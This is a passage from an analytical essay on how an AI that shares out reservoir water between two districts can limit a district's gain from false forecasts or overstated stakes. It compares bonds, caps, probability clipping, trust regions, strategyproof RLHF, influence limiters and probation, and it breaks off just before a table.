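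Paying interest on deposits could help a water district meet the condition. Suppose A discounts benefits by 3% a year but has to borrow its deposit at 8%. The holding cost is then above the threshold, so a larger deposit could give A more reason to lie if A no longer had to post one after lying. If the deposit earned 6% interest, the net cost would fall to 2%, below the threshold. The districts could also require A to replace any deposit it loses. A would then pay the holding cost whether or not it lied, so the cost would no longer be a reason to lie. This works only if A can afford the replacement.

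Gatta and colleagues also compare agents that start from scratch after cheating with agents that keep part of their reputation. If each level of reputation has the same value in both cases, cheating is at least as attractive to an established agent that keeps part of its reputation as to one that loses it all. A floor similarly lets A keep influence after a lie, so A may need a larger stake than a principal that could lose everything.

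### Why bonds are rare even where people have money

Poverty may not be the main obstacle to bonds. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* asks why employers spend heavily on monitoring staff but rarely ask for bonds, even though a large enough bond would deter theft without that expense.

The paper considers four limits on bonding, beginning with workers' lack of cash. Most workers have some savings, so employers could at least demand small bonds or pay nothing at first, but few do. Lack of cash therefore seems inadequate to explain why bonds are rare.

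Workers may also fear that an employer will invent a fault to keep the bond. Giving forfeited bonds to charity does not remove this danger, because the employer can still threaten to declare a fault unless the worker accepts worse conditions. If B decided when A was at fault, B could use the same threat to win A's support on other matters, wherever the money went. According to the paper, this fear probably does not limit the bonds that most employers can obtain. If it did, large firms with reputations to protect should find it easier to obtain bonds and so pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages.

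The law is a third limit. English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the loss from the breach. A court might therefore refuse to enforce A's forfeit of 10, since B loses only 2 from A's lie. According to the paper, though, few employment cases test this rule, which suggests that employers seldom reach the legal limit.

According to the paper, social limits probably matter most. Managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem larger than the offence, and honest workers may resent a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust. Measures against a few dishonest workers can do more harm than good if they antagonise the others. District A might similarly resent a demand for money from a neighbour that had just guaranteed its influence.

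Deposits are more common where a business cannot easily turn away customers who have caused trouble before. The paper's examples are firms that rent out bicycles, cars and video cassettes. Landlords, by contrast, often charge less than the market rent, so that tenants have a reason to behave well and stay. A principal with a floor is more like the bicycle customer, because the other principals cannot threaten to exclude it. Deposits may therefore be more useful to the districts than their rarity in employment suggests.

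### Bail, oil wells and injunctions

Courts and regulators demand bonds and face the same trade-off between deterrence and exclusion. A defendant who posts cash bail can lose it by failing to appear, which is easy to prove. But an amount that hardly matters to a rich defendant can keep a poor one in jail before trial.

Texas requires oil and gas operators to post financial security for plugging their wells. Otherwise a small company could take the profits while a well was producing, then go bankrupt when it had to pay for the plugging. Shavell's analysis implies that this requirement should drive out some small operators and give the others more reason to avoid damage. An operator's exit may not harm society if its business was profitable only because others paid for the clean-up. But A's departure would defeat the purpose of the floor, which the districts agreed to in order to keep both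 of them in the arrangement.

Preliminary injunctions are closer to claims made to a shared AI, because a court grants them before it has fully established the facts. Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally requires the party seeking an injunction to post security for the costs and damages of anyone it wrongfully restrains. The judge decides the amount. Security set this way would cover B's losses from a false claim but would be too small to deter A.

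Judges sometimes set only a nominal bond, which lets a party without money seek a court order but gives it little to lose. They can rely partly on their own assessment of how likely the party is to win, which they make before granting the order. Similarly, when A cannot back a claim with money, the AI could ask for recorded evidence, such as gauge readings, before acting on the claim.

### Making bonds affordable

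If each bond is set as a share of the principal's wealth, a poor principal can afford it, but it can be too small to deter lying. If A owns 40 and B owns 1,000, a 10% bond is 4 for A and 100 for B. A's gain from lying does not shrink with its wealth, so the bond needed to deter it is still 10. A poor district may value money more than a rich one does, but this applies to what it gains by lying as well as to the bond it could lose.

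Wealth-scaled bonds also give a district a reason to look poor. Shavell notes that people can shield assets from liability, and A could do this by moving money into a separate canal company. In the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, a forecaster who understates its budget loses influence. An influence floor weakens that deterrent because A keeps some influence however little it deposits.

Several districts could instead pool their money, with each paying a premium and the pool covering any forfeit. In Shavell's earlier example, insurance against the full harm of 100 costs 10, so people with assets of 10 can take part, whereas the asset requirement was 50. Those who would gain only 5 stay out because the premium is more than their gain.

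Insurance can also make people less careful. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care and so charge careful people less, but may do worse if they cannot. In another of his examples, care costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes care, because it saves them 2.50 on average. If a rule requires 60 in assets and insurance combined, the person pays about 1.76 for cover of 11.76, which leaves 48.24 to lose. Care then saves only 2.41 on average, so the person no longer takes it.

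A pool does even less to prevent deliberate lies. If A provides 4 of a bond of 10 and the pool provides the other 6, A still loses only 4 when a lie fails. The pool's money would compensate B without deterring A, unless the pool could check A's forecasting or charge A higher premiums later. With only two districts, B would in effect be insuring itself against A.

A wealthier body could guarantee A's bond instead. Shavell discusses making related parties liable, as the law does when it holds firms responsible for harm their employees cause. This reduces risk if the related party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. A state government might meet both conditions for a water district. But a guarantor with enough control to prevent A's lies could also tell A what to claim.

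The bond could also be in influence credits instead of money. Suppose each district receives the same number of credits every year, cannot sell them, and needs them for its claims to count. A district forfeits some of them if its claim misses by a large amount. A poor district then has as many credits to lose as a rich one. But the forfeit still has to outweigh the gain from lying. If an honest claim is worth 1 a week to A because it leads to better releases, a forfeit worth 10 means the AI must ignore A's claims for ten weeks. Meanwhile, the AI also loses any useful information in those claims, and B receives no compensation.

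The value of credits also depends on how long they last. If unused credits expire at the end of the year, A risks little by lying in the final weeks. If they carry over, A can save them for one important decision. Gatta and colleagues find a similar danger with reputation. In their limiting case without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ exceeds f/(1 − β), that is, when one theft is worth more than a lifetime of fees on the same volume of business. In their baseline, θ is 0.70 and f is 0.06. A better reputation therefore discourages cheating if β is 0.95, because the fees are worth 1.20, but encourages it if β is 0.90, because they are worth 0.60. A district with a large store of credits could likewise do best by risking them all on a false claim during a severe drought.

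## Caps on how far one claim can move a decision

A cap limits how far a principal's claims can move the AI's decision, so it works even on a principal that has nothing to forfeit. Without a cap, how far the claims can move the decision depends on both the principal's weight and the numbers the principal supplies, because the AI multiplies the two.

### Why a small weight can still decide

Besides its forecasts, District A tells the AI how much it values each outcome. Suppose A reports that holding the water this week is worth 1,000 to it, and B reports that releasing the water is worth 10. With weights of 0.10 and 0.90, holding contributes 100 to the sum and releasing contributes 9, so the AI holds the water. Even with a weight of 0.01, A would win by 10 to 9.9.

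The figure of 1,000 may mean very little. A principal's preferences determine its utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so A could multiply all its figures by 100 and still describe the same preferences. The floor guarantees A a weight of 0.10 but does not limit the size of the numbers that weight multiplies. Measuring utilities in money would fix the unit, though A could still overstate what a harvest is worth.

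### Putting utilities on a common scale

The districts can cap stated stakes by scoring each district's outcomes from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 1 for its best. Economists call the practice of adding up utilities on such scales relative utilitarianism. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends it to groups whose members disagree about what is likely. Brandl derives a single rule from six conditions. The rule averages the members' beliefs and adds up their rescaled utilities.

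The result depends mainly on two conditions. The first requires the group's ranking to move with a member's preferences, but only where differences in belief do not affect the comparison. The second requires that the group's ranking of the options on a list not depend on what members think of any extra option that every member considers exactly as good as one already on the list. Another condition requires that all members be treated alike. Without it, each member can have one fixed weight for its utilities and a different fixed weight for its beliefs. These conditions support the common scale as a fair way to combine true preferences, but Brandl does not present it as a defence against false ones.

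It still provides some defence. On this scale, A's part of the sum always lies between 0 and 0.10, so A can shift the total for any release by at most 0.10. If the AI uses each district's own forecasts to calculate that district's utility, the release it chooses will never leave B worse off than any alternative would by more than 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, of B's scale, whatever A says about its stakes or the inflow.

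The protection is weaker for small decisions. In the earlier example, holding was worth 10 to A if inflow was low, and releasing was worth 2 to B if inflow was high. If these are the largest stakes either district ever has, both become 1 on the common scale. Holding then contributes at most 0.10, releasing contributes 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, and A's false claim fails. But if the scales must also cover disasters worth 100 to each district, the week's stakes shrink to 0.10 and 0.02. If A then claims a 0.01 chance of high inflow, holding contributes 0.0099 and releasing 0.0090, so A's false claim succeeds again.

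A can also exaggerate within the scale. Suppose the AI can hold all the water, release part of it or release all of it, and A falsely reports that a partial release is worth nothing to A.

| Decision | A's true value | B's value | Sum if A is honest | Sum if A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Partial release | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.917 | 0.837 |
| Full release | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

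The lie changes the decision from a partial release to holding, which gains A 0.20 on its scale and costs B 0.03.

The common scale does most harm when A's stakes are in fact larger. If A's farms would lose 1,000 without the water and B can never lose more than 10, the AI still compares 0.10 with 0.90. It releases the water, costing A 1,000 to save B at most 10. A could offer to pay B to let the water be held, and any price between 10 and 1,000 would leave both better off. The offer would also be evidence that A's stake is real, but a poor district may be unable to pay even when its need is genuine.

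#### Averaging beliefs

Brandl's other step, averaging beliefs, also caps a claim's effect. If the AI gives the districts' forecasts the same weights as their utilities, A's claim can move the combined probability by at most 0.10. In the coin-flip week, A's claim of 0.01 lowers the combined probability of high inflow from 0.50 to 0.451. With the original stakes of 10 and 2, holding is worth 0.10 × 0.549 × 10 = 0.55 and releasing is worth 0.90 × 0.451 × 2 = 0.81. The AI therefore releases the water despite A's claim.

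Averaging has drawbacks too. The AI now serves A using forecasts that give B's beliefs nine-tenths of the weight, even when A is better informed. It also gives up bets like the one on the cake.

### Clipping stated probabilities

The AI can instead clip A's forecasts, treating any claim above 0.60 as 0.60 and any claim below 0.40 as 0.40, both when it chooses a release and when it updates the weights. A's claim of 0.01 then counts as 0.40, so holding is worth only 0.10 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.60, against 0.90 for releasing, and A's forecast can no longer change the decision. But clipping forecasts doesn't limit overstated stakes. If A reports a stake of 1,000, holding is worth 60 even with the clipped forecast. The districts need both caps if A can misstate both its forecasts and its values.

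Clipping also reduces the weight A can gain by bluffing. Under a truncating floor without clipping, a claim of 0.99 on a coin flip raises A's expected weight by 0.040. If the claim is clipped to 0.60, A's weight rises to 0.118 when inflow is high and stays at 0.100 when it is low, so A still has an expected gain of 0.009 from bluffing. The table compares this with A's gain from an honest claim of 0.90, when B claims 0.50 in both cases.

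| Highest claim the AI accepts | Gain from claiming 0.99 on a coin flip | Gain from an honest claim of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 0.70 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Once the cap is at 0.80, tightening it further shrinks both gains in the same proportion, because the AI cannot tell the bluff from the honest claim. The gain from bluffing disappears only if the cap is so tight that the AI ignores A's forecasts entirely.

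A fixed range also works badly when the usual probability lies outside it. Suppose both districts believe that the chance of high inflow is 0.10, and B says so. With the range of 0.40 to 0.60, a claim of 0.99 gives A an expected weight of 0.130, not much below the 0.142 it would have without a cap. Even an honest claim of 0.10 counts as 0.40, which gives A an undeserved 0.121. With a range of 0 to 0.20, the bluff gives A only 0.108, and an honest claim leaves it at 0.100. The AI should therefore centre the range on a baseline, such as how often inflow has been high in that week of past years. Using B's forecast as the baseline would let B set the limits on A's claims.

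### How wide the range should be

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out the best range for a decision maker who does not fully trust an adviser. The adviser has useful information and reports a probability for each possible state of the world. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and reports truthfully. Otherwise it can report anything, and the decision maker assumes nothing about how it will behave. She chooses the rule that maximises

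α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any false reports could cause)

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a trust region, a connected set of reports that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had sent the closest report inside it. Here the distance from a report m to a trusted report t is

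(best payoff if m is true) − (payoff from acting on t if m is true)

The closest trusted report is therefore the one she would lose least by acting on if the original report were true.

The proof starts from the fact that a false adviser can send any report. The damage it can do therefore depends only on which responses the decision maker is ever willing to make, not on which report leads to which response. So she can answer each report with the allowed response that would do best if the report were true. Allowing more responses helps her when the adviser is truthful but exposes her to more harm when it is false, so she still has to decide how large the set of allowed responses should be.

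She also does not need to commit to the rule in advance. If there are finitely many possible reports and kinds of private information she might have, a hostile adviser has a strategy against which her clipped response is best after every report. She would then follow the rule even if she could reconsider each time.

#### Two possible states

With two states, such as high and low inflow, the trust region is an interval around the prior probability, which is what the decision maker believes before any advice. Dworczak and Smolin give an exact solution for a doctor deciding whether to order more tests after an AI system has read an X-ray. The patient is sick or healthy, the doctor has some information of her own, and every AI belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If both kinds of correct decision are worth the same, the lower end of the interval is

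(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α

when α is above one half, and the upper end is 1 minus this number.

| Chance that the adviser is truthful | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | None |
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

An adviser with a 0.75 chance of being truthful shows how the ends of the range are calculated. A false adviser does most harm by sending a high report when its true belief is below 0.50. Reports of 0.64 or more therefore come from a truthful adviser about 68% of the time, with an average belief of 0.82, and from a false adviser the other 32%, with an average belief of 0.25. The combined average is 0.64, so the doctor is right to treat any such report as 0.64. A cap that holds A to between 0.40 and 0.60 would suit districts that expected A to be truthful about 69%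 of the time, if the rest of the model fitted them.

Extreme reports remain suspect even from an adviser that is truthful 99% of the time, because it rarely has such strong evidence when it is truthful but can claim to have it every time it is not.

#### More states or fewer actions

With only two states, advice has no guaranteed value unless α is above one half. With more states, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose inflow is equally likely to be low, normal or high, and the adviser knows which. If it tells the truth one time in three and otherwise names each wrong level equally often, it gives each report a third of the time whatever the inflow, and the decision maker learns nothing. If it tells the truth more often, no pattern of lies can hide the information completely, so the threshold is one third. With ten equally likely levels, it is one tenth. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the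 threshold for N states lies between 1/N and one half, provided any information would improve the decision.

The answer is different again if the decision maker has only two actions and no information of her own. It is then generally best to trust either every report or none. Suppose that releasing water is better than holding it by 6 in half of all weeks and worse by 4 in the other half. Always releasing earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 more than always holding. Following a truthful adviser earns 3 more than always holding, since the water stays in the reservoir in the bad weeks, and following a hostile one earns 2 less. Trust is worthwhile if 3α − 2(1 − α) is more than 1, which requires α to be above 0.60. In general, if G is the gain from the good weeks and L the loss from the bad ones, each averaged over all weeks, the threshold is the larger of G and L, divided by G + L.

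The reservoir AI faces this kind of choice if it can only hold or release. In the coin-flip example, A had to claim less than 0.10 to change the decision. If the allowed range starts at 0.40, A can no longer change it, but if the range starts at 0.05, A can do so as easily as before. A partial cap makes more sense when the dam's gates have many settings, because the AI can then respond a little to a claim it only partly trusts.

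#### An adviser whom the AI must also serve

The floor guarantees that A's welfare counts in the sum, but it does not require the AI to believe A's forecasts. The AI can therefore cap those forecasts without taking away A's weight.

However, clipping A's claim does more harm than clipping the adviser's does in the theory. Dworczak and Smolin's decision maker cares only about her own payoff, so she loses only information when she ignores the adviser. The AI also acts for A, and a clipped forecast can make it serve A badly. Suppose A's gauges show that the chance of high inflow is only 0.05, while B still claims 0.50. Under the agreed weights, holding is worth 0.10 × 0.95 × 10 = 0.95 and releasing is worth 0.90, so the AI should hold. If it clips A's claim to 0.40, it releases the water. By A's sound estimate, this lowers A's expected payoff by 9.5 and raises B's by 0.1.

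Assuming a hostile adviser is too pessimistic for A, which wants water for its farms and does not want to harm B for its own sake. If A lies to influence the release, it will usually claim that the week will be dry. The AI could therefore clip A's dry forecasts more tightly than its wet ones, although A could still bluff in either direction to increase its weight.

The districts also have no reliable estimate of α. In the theory, α is a fixed property of the adviser, but A's honesty depends partly on the cap. A tight cap leaves A little to gain from lying, so A may become more truthful. That would seem to justify a wider range, which would give A more to gain from lying again.

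### Medians and votes

Caps can also limit how far one person's exaggerated preferences move an AI that learns from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare an AI system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce the kind of output labellers prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the trained system in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever get a system they like better by misreporting.

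A single strategic labeller can ruin the result of an existing method meant to maximise the labellers' total welfare. Suppose ten labellers influence the choice between two answers. Nine of them each value the first answer at about 1 and the second at 0. The tenth values the first at 0 and the second at 0.01. The second answer also has a feature, such as a turn of phrase, that nobody cares about. The tenth labeller pretends to care about it nine times as much as any other labeller cares about anything, and the method chooses the second answer by a narrow margin. Total welfare falls from about 9 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. A common scale would prevent this, because the tenth labeller could then add at most 1 to the second answer's total.

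But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one where no labeller can gain by misreporting) for k labellers can end up with no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses a classic result about voting: when there are at least three options, a rule that nobody can manipulate must always follow one fixed voter, limit the outcome to two fixed options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds. Following one fixed labeller out of ten might produce an answer worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, when another answer was worth nearly 1 to all ten.

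#### The median method

Their own method uses medians, which one extreme report cannot move far. Suppose five districts value extra storage at −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so either measure would support more storage. If the first district claims −30 instead, the average falls to −4.8, but the median is still 1.

The program first uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much that person values each feature of the AI's behaviour. It then takes the median across labellers for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many sets of medians are possible, so the program scores each way of behaving by the set least favourable to it and chooses the one with the highest score.

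The method needs an assumption to escape the voting result. The AI must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, so that only the sign of each median matters. A labeller who likes a feature then gains nothing by claiming to love it, since this leaves the median's sign unchanged, and could only lose by claiming to dislike it. If the program knew everyone's reported values exactly, honesty would always be optimal. With limited data, an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero, and a labeller may gain a little by exaggerating to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain is at most proportional to

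κ × √(d/n)

apart from a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons say little about some of the behaviours the AI might adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The welfare loss has two parts. One is at most proportional to √(d/k) and arises because a median can differ from an average. Adding labellers shrinks it, but collecting more data from the same labellers does not. The other comes from estimation error and is at most proportional to k√(d/n), so larger groups need more comparisons from each person. The same limits apply if labellers exaggerate in ways that are always safe for them, because such exaggeration never reverses the sign of a preference.

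The districts would gain little from this method. A median that gave B's report a weight of 0.90 would always equal B's report, so A's guaranteed weight would have no effect. The features of a reservoir are also hard to adjust separately, since storing more water for A's farms leaves less room to hold B's floodwater.

#### Taking turns at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI can remove the gain from exaggeration by counting only which option each person prefers. In one version, the AI picks a person at random for each decision and does what that person wants. In the reservoir example, the AI would follow A's wishes with probability 0.10 and B's with probability 0.90. A would keep a real share of influence but gain nothing by overstating its stakes.

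The proof requires the districts to fix these probabilities in advance. If the probabilities depended on each district's forecasting record, A could again gain by bluffing to increase its weight. Making each district's guaranteed minimum weight also its maximum would avoid this problem, but then neither district could earn influence by being accurate.

This rule also ignores how much a decision matters. If A really would lose 1,000 and B only 10, following A one time in ten preserves an expected 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 10 = 109, whereas always holding the water would preserve 1,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit relative to the best achievable welfare. The loss is worst when a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes.

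Losses were only limited in data on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language model responses. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, so the minority usually also favoured the majority's choice. In the other two datasets, people disagreed more about which option was better, but still not in the lopsided pattern of the worst case. People's ordinary preferences are a poor guide to emergencies, though, where one group may have far more at stake than the rest.

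### When one principal alone sees a danger

A cap may prevent a principal from changing a decision when its information matters most. Suppose A's sensors in the hills show a 0.90 chance of a landslide that would send a wave over the dam. B has no such sensors and puts the chance at 0.01. B would lose 1,000 from the wave and 50 from an emergency release beforehand, so the release is worthwhile if the chance of a landslide is above 0.05.

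Even without a cap, A's warning may have no effect. If the AI calculates each district's utility from that district's own forecasts, it puts B's expected loss at only 10 and does not act unless B revises its forecast. Averaging the forecasts works better because A's information can then protect B. With weights of 0.10 and 0.90, the combined probability is 0.099, and the AI releases the water.

Whether a cap blocks the warning depends on its width. If a looser cap counts A's claim as 0.60, the combined probability is 0.069, which is still enough to trigger an emergency release. If a tighter cap keeps A within 0.10 of B's forecast, the claim counts as 0.11, the combined probability is 0.020, and the AI does nothing. But the looser cap would also let A trigger a release in any week by claiming a chance of more than 0.41.

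Dworczak and Smolin's theory partly answers the objection. When missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the trust region moves up, so the doctor believes alarming reports a little more and reassuring ones a little less. But in their example, with α at 0.75, making a correct decision about a sick patient four times as valuable moves the region only from 0.360–0.640 to about 0.362–0.642.

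The higher stakes affect the decision much more than they affect the weight of the AI's report. A report of 0.99 counts as about 0.64 in either case. If correct decisions about sick and healthy patients are worth the same, the doctor orders tests when her own information puts the chance of illness above 0.36. If a correct decision about a sick patient is worth four times as much, she orders them when that chance is above 0.12. A clipped warning can therefore still prompt action if the decision maker fully accounts for how serious the danger is.

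For rare dangers, clipping probabilities is safer than compressing stakes onto a common scale, because clipping leaves the size of the possible loss intact. Compression can make the loss of A's farms count for less than a minor inconvenience to B. But A can also invent a catastrophe, so the AI should count a large stake in full only when someone other than A can confirm it, for example from crop records or a map of the area that would flood.

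Dworczak and Smolin also suggest sending extreme reports for further checks, such as a second opinion or human approval. In the reservoir example, a claim beyond the cap could trigger an inspection of the hillside. Suppose an inspection costs 2 and reliably finds any real danger, and a landslide threatens the dam once in 100 weeks. Even if A raised an alarm every week, the 100 inspections would cost 200 and the one emergency release would cost 50, and together they would prevent a loss of 1,000.

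The AI could also relax the cap for a principal with a good record, but A would have few chances to build one if the danger arises only once in 100 weeks. Inspections work without any record, as long as there is time to do them. If the landslide could come within hours, the AI could start a partial release as soon as A raises the alarm and stop it if the inspection finds nothing. B would then bear part of the loss from each false alarm.

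## Influence earned by accuracy, and probation after a large miss

A fixed cap limits the harm District A can do in one week, but A can repeat it the next week. The cap also restricts a well-informed district as much as a bluffing one. The AI could instead start with a tight limit and loosen it as A's claims prove useful.

Resnick and Sami designed a limit of this kind in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Recommender systems use people's past ratings to suggest films, books or articles, so sellers have a reason to cheat them. At the news site Digg, for example, a side market let people pay for high ratings on their articles.

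### How the Influence Limiter works

The Influence Limiter keeps a balance for each rater. Before a rating arrives, the system has already predicted how much a particular user will like an item, and the rating moves that prediction. If the user later rates the item, the system checks whether the move made the prediction more or less accurate and raises or lowers the rater's balance accordingly. It limits the influence of each rating so that the most harm it could do is no larger than the rater's current balance.

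Every balance starts at a small allowance, c/n. The designers choose c, the total damage they will tolerate, and n, the number of fake accounts they want to withstand. No balance can fall below zero, so an account's harm can exceed the help it has already given by at most c/n, and n accounts together can do at most c in net damage. This limit holds under mild assumptions about how the attacker behaves, however many raters are honest.

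In the reservoir example, suppose the AI starts each week from B's forecast and scores forecasts with the quadratic rule. It moves the forecast toward A's claim by a fraction equal to A's balance, up to the whole distance. The quadratic charge never exceeds 1, so the harm A can do stays within its balance. With an allowance of 0.02, a claim of 0.90 against B's 0.50 moves the forecast to 0.508. If inflow turns out to be high, the charge falls from 0.250 to 0.242 and A's balance rises to 0.028. After 13 such results in a row, the balance passes 1 and the AI uses A's claims as its forecasts.

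A district gains nothing by bluffing under this rule. If inflow is really a coin flip, A's claims of 0.90 fail half the time. A hit multiplies a small balance by about 1.4 and a miss by about 0.6, so one of each leaves A with about 84% of what it had. Resnick and Sami conclude that a rater who wants the most influence does best by rating honestly.

They contrast this with static limits that stay the same for everyone. A static limit prevents damage on each item, while theirs bounds net damage over all items, so it can give an informative rater more influence over time. The drawback is that a trusted rater can do a lot of harm at once. If A has built up a balance of 0.80 and B says 0.50, a false claim that high inflow is certain moves the forecast to 0.90. When inflow turns out low, this adds 0.56 to the charge and uses up most of A's balance. Apart from the allowance, the AI's forecasts would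 still be no worse overall than if A had never joined. But the balance measures only forecasting error, so A could earn it in wet weeks, when the release hardly matters, and use it in a drought. To prevent this, the districts could multiply each week's help or harm by the value of the water at stake.

The limiter also measures only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker may use one rating to distort the predictions that follow later ratings, and that this is easier in a recommender system than in a market because the attacker can work out how the program will respond. If B's engineers revise their forecasts after reading A's, A can do harm that never appears in its balance.

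### The cost to honest raters

While A builds its balance, the AI ignores much of what A knows. In the example, 13 claims of 0.90 that all came true would have reduced the quadratic charge by 3.1 if the AI had trusted A from the start. With the limiter, the reduction is only about 1.1, a loss of 2.1 (the figures are rounded). Cutting the allowance to a tenth, 0.002, delays full trust to 20 hits and raises the loss to 3.7. The loss grows slowly because each hit multiplies the balance by a roughly constant factor, so a starting balance ten times smaller takes only about seven more hits to make up.

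Resnick and Sami prove in general that the total information the limiter discards from an honest rater, across all items, is at most of order log(n/c).

They also prove, using attackers who rate at random, that every system with the same protection must discard that much in the worst case. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each guess a series of coin flips. About one will get the first ten right by luck, so the system cannot yet trust an account with ten hits. With a million accounts, about one will get the first 20 right. A system that withstands more accounts has to wait longer before trusting anyone. The wait grows with the logarithm of n, so if an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a safe system must ignore everybody. During the wait, an informed rater looks the same as a lucky guesser, so the system has to limit both.

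The reservoir has two known members, so the districts need a much smaller allowance for fakes than a website does. But a floor guarantees them the influence that the limiter would take away.

### Why a permanent floor removes the limit on total harm

Suppose the AI averages the districts' forecasts, with a weight of 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B, and measures error by logarithmic loss. A does the most harm by giving the actual outcome a probability of zero. The pooled probability is then 0.90 times B's, so the week's loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, higher than it would be with B's forecast alone.

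Without a floor, 0.105 is also the most that A can add to the pool's loss over its whole membership. Under the ordinary update, the pool's probability for a whole series of outcomes is 0.10 times A's probability plus 0.90 times B's. That sum is at least 0.90 times B's probability, so the pool's total loss never exceeds B's by more than 0.105. With a permanent floor of 0.10, A can add 0.105 every week, or 5.5 in a year and 55 in ten years.

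A would have to be completely wrong every week to do this. A district that claims certainty on coin flips is right half the time and adds only about 0.005 a week on average, but its total still passes 0.105 after about 21 weeks and keeps growing. A smaller floor slows the growth but does not stop it. A floor of 0.01 still allows up to 0.010 a week.

Applying an Influence Limiter only to A's forecasts would restore the bound on the damage those forecasts can do and, like a cap on them, would not change A's weight. But A would then have no guarantee that the AI takes A's evidence into account.

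### Earned standing on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, lets contributors earn and lose influence. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X displays a note under the post if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists the conditions for joining: at least six months on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the rules. Contributors then have one impact score for writing and another for rating. They already had to earn the right to write notes when the programme was called Birdwatch. In 2022, Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes* explained that newcomers would start with a rating score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. Contributors who repeatedly wrote unhelpful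 notes would lose points and might temporarily lose the right to write. They could raise their scores by rating other people's notes well.

A contributor's past notes can also affect whether their ratings count. According to *Contributor scores*, a page of X's technical documentation from 2024, contributors need at least five notes rated helpful for every one rated unhelpful, or the second round of scoring leaves out their ratings. X still counts notes rated unhelpful after a contributor deletes them.

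On X, AI programs that write notes must also earn their standing. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an admission test for these programs and a quota that depends on how often their notes succeed. Human raters still decide which notes appear. The quota keeps a program from using up the raters' limited attention with thousands of poor notes.

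Once contributors pass the filter, though, X's model gives their ratings equal influence on a note's estimated quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a graded weight instead. Their model explains each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + s × note's quality + rater's leaning × note's leaning + noise

The leanings are positions on a political scale that the program estimates from the ratings. The number s measures how closely a rater's scores follow quality after the program removes the effect of politics. X's existing model sets s at 1 for everyone. Goyal and colleagues estimate s separately for each rater and give raters with a higher s more influence.

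They tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. Simulated coordinated attacks, added to the real data, also moved its quality estimates much less. But the real data contain no independent measure of a note's quality, so the method favours raters who agree with an estimate that comes from everyone's ratings. A rater who alone spots an error could lose influence. The districts can check inflow forecasts against a gauge, so earned weight is safer for those forecasts than for notes about politics.

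Caution has a drawback on X as well. Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated the Community Notes algorithm in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) and found that it suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

### Probation with a protected minimum

The districts can keep both a floor and a lasting record if the AI stores them separately. Under probation, A's influence never falls below 0.10. The AI also records the weight A would have without the floor, and it does not raise that record to 0.10 after a miss. A's influence exceeds 0.10 only while the recorded weight is above 0.10.

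In the earlier coin-flip week, A's failed claim of 0.99 against B's 0.50 cuts A's recorded weight from 0.10 to 0.002 and divides the ratio of A's weight to B's by 50. Each later 0.99 claim that comes true multiplies the ratio by 1.98. Five hits in a row multiply it by about 30 and six by about 60, so A needs six straight hits to recover, and the chance of that on coin flips is 1 in 64.

An honest recovery takes much longer. If the true chance of high inflow is 0.60 each week, and A says so while B still says 0.50, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

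0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020

To undo the miss, it must rise by ln 50, or 3.91. That takes about 194 weeks, which is nearly four years.

The next table shows when this deters a bluff. It assumes that A bluffs at most once, then makes honest claims of 0.60 against B's 0.50, and that 60% of weeks are high. The last column averages the two outcomes of the bluff.

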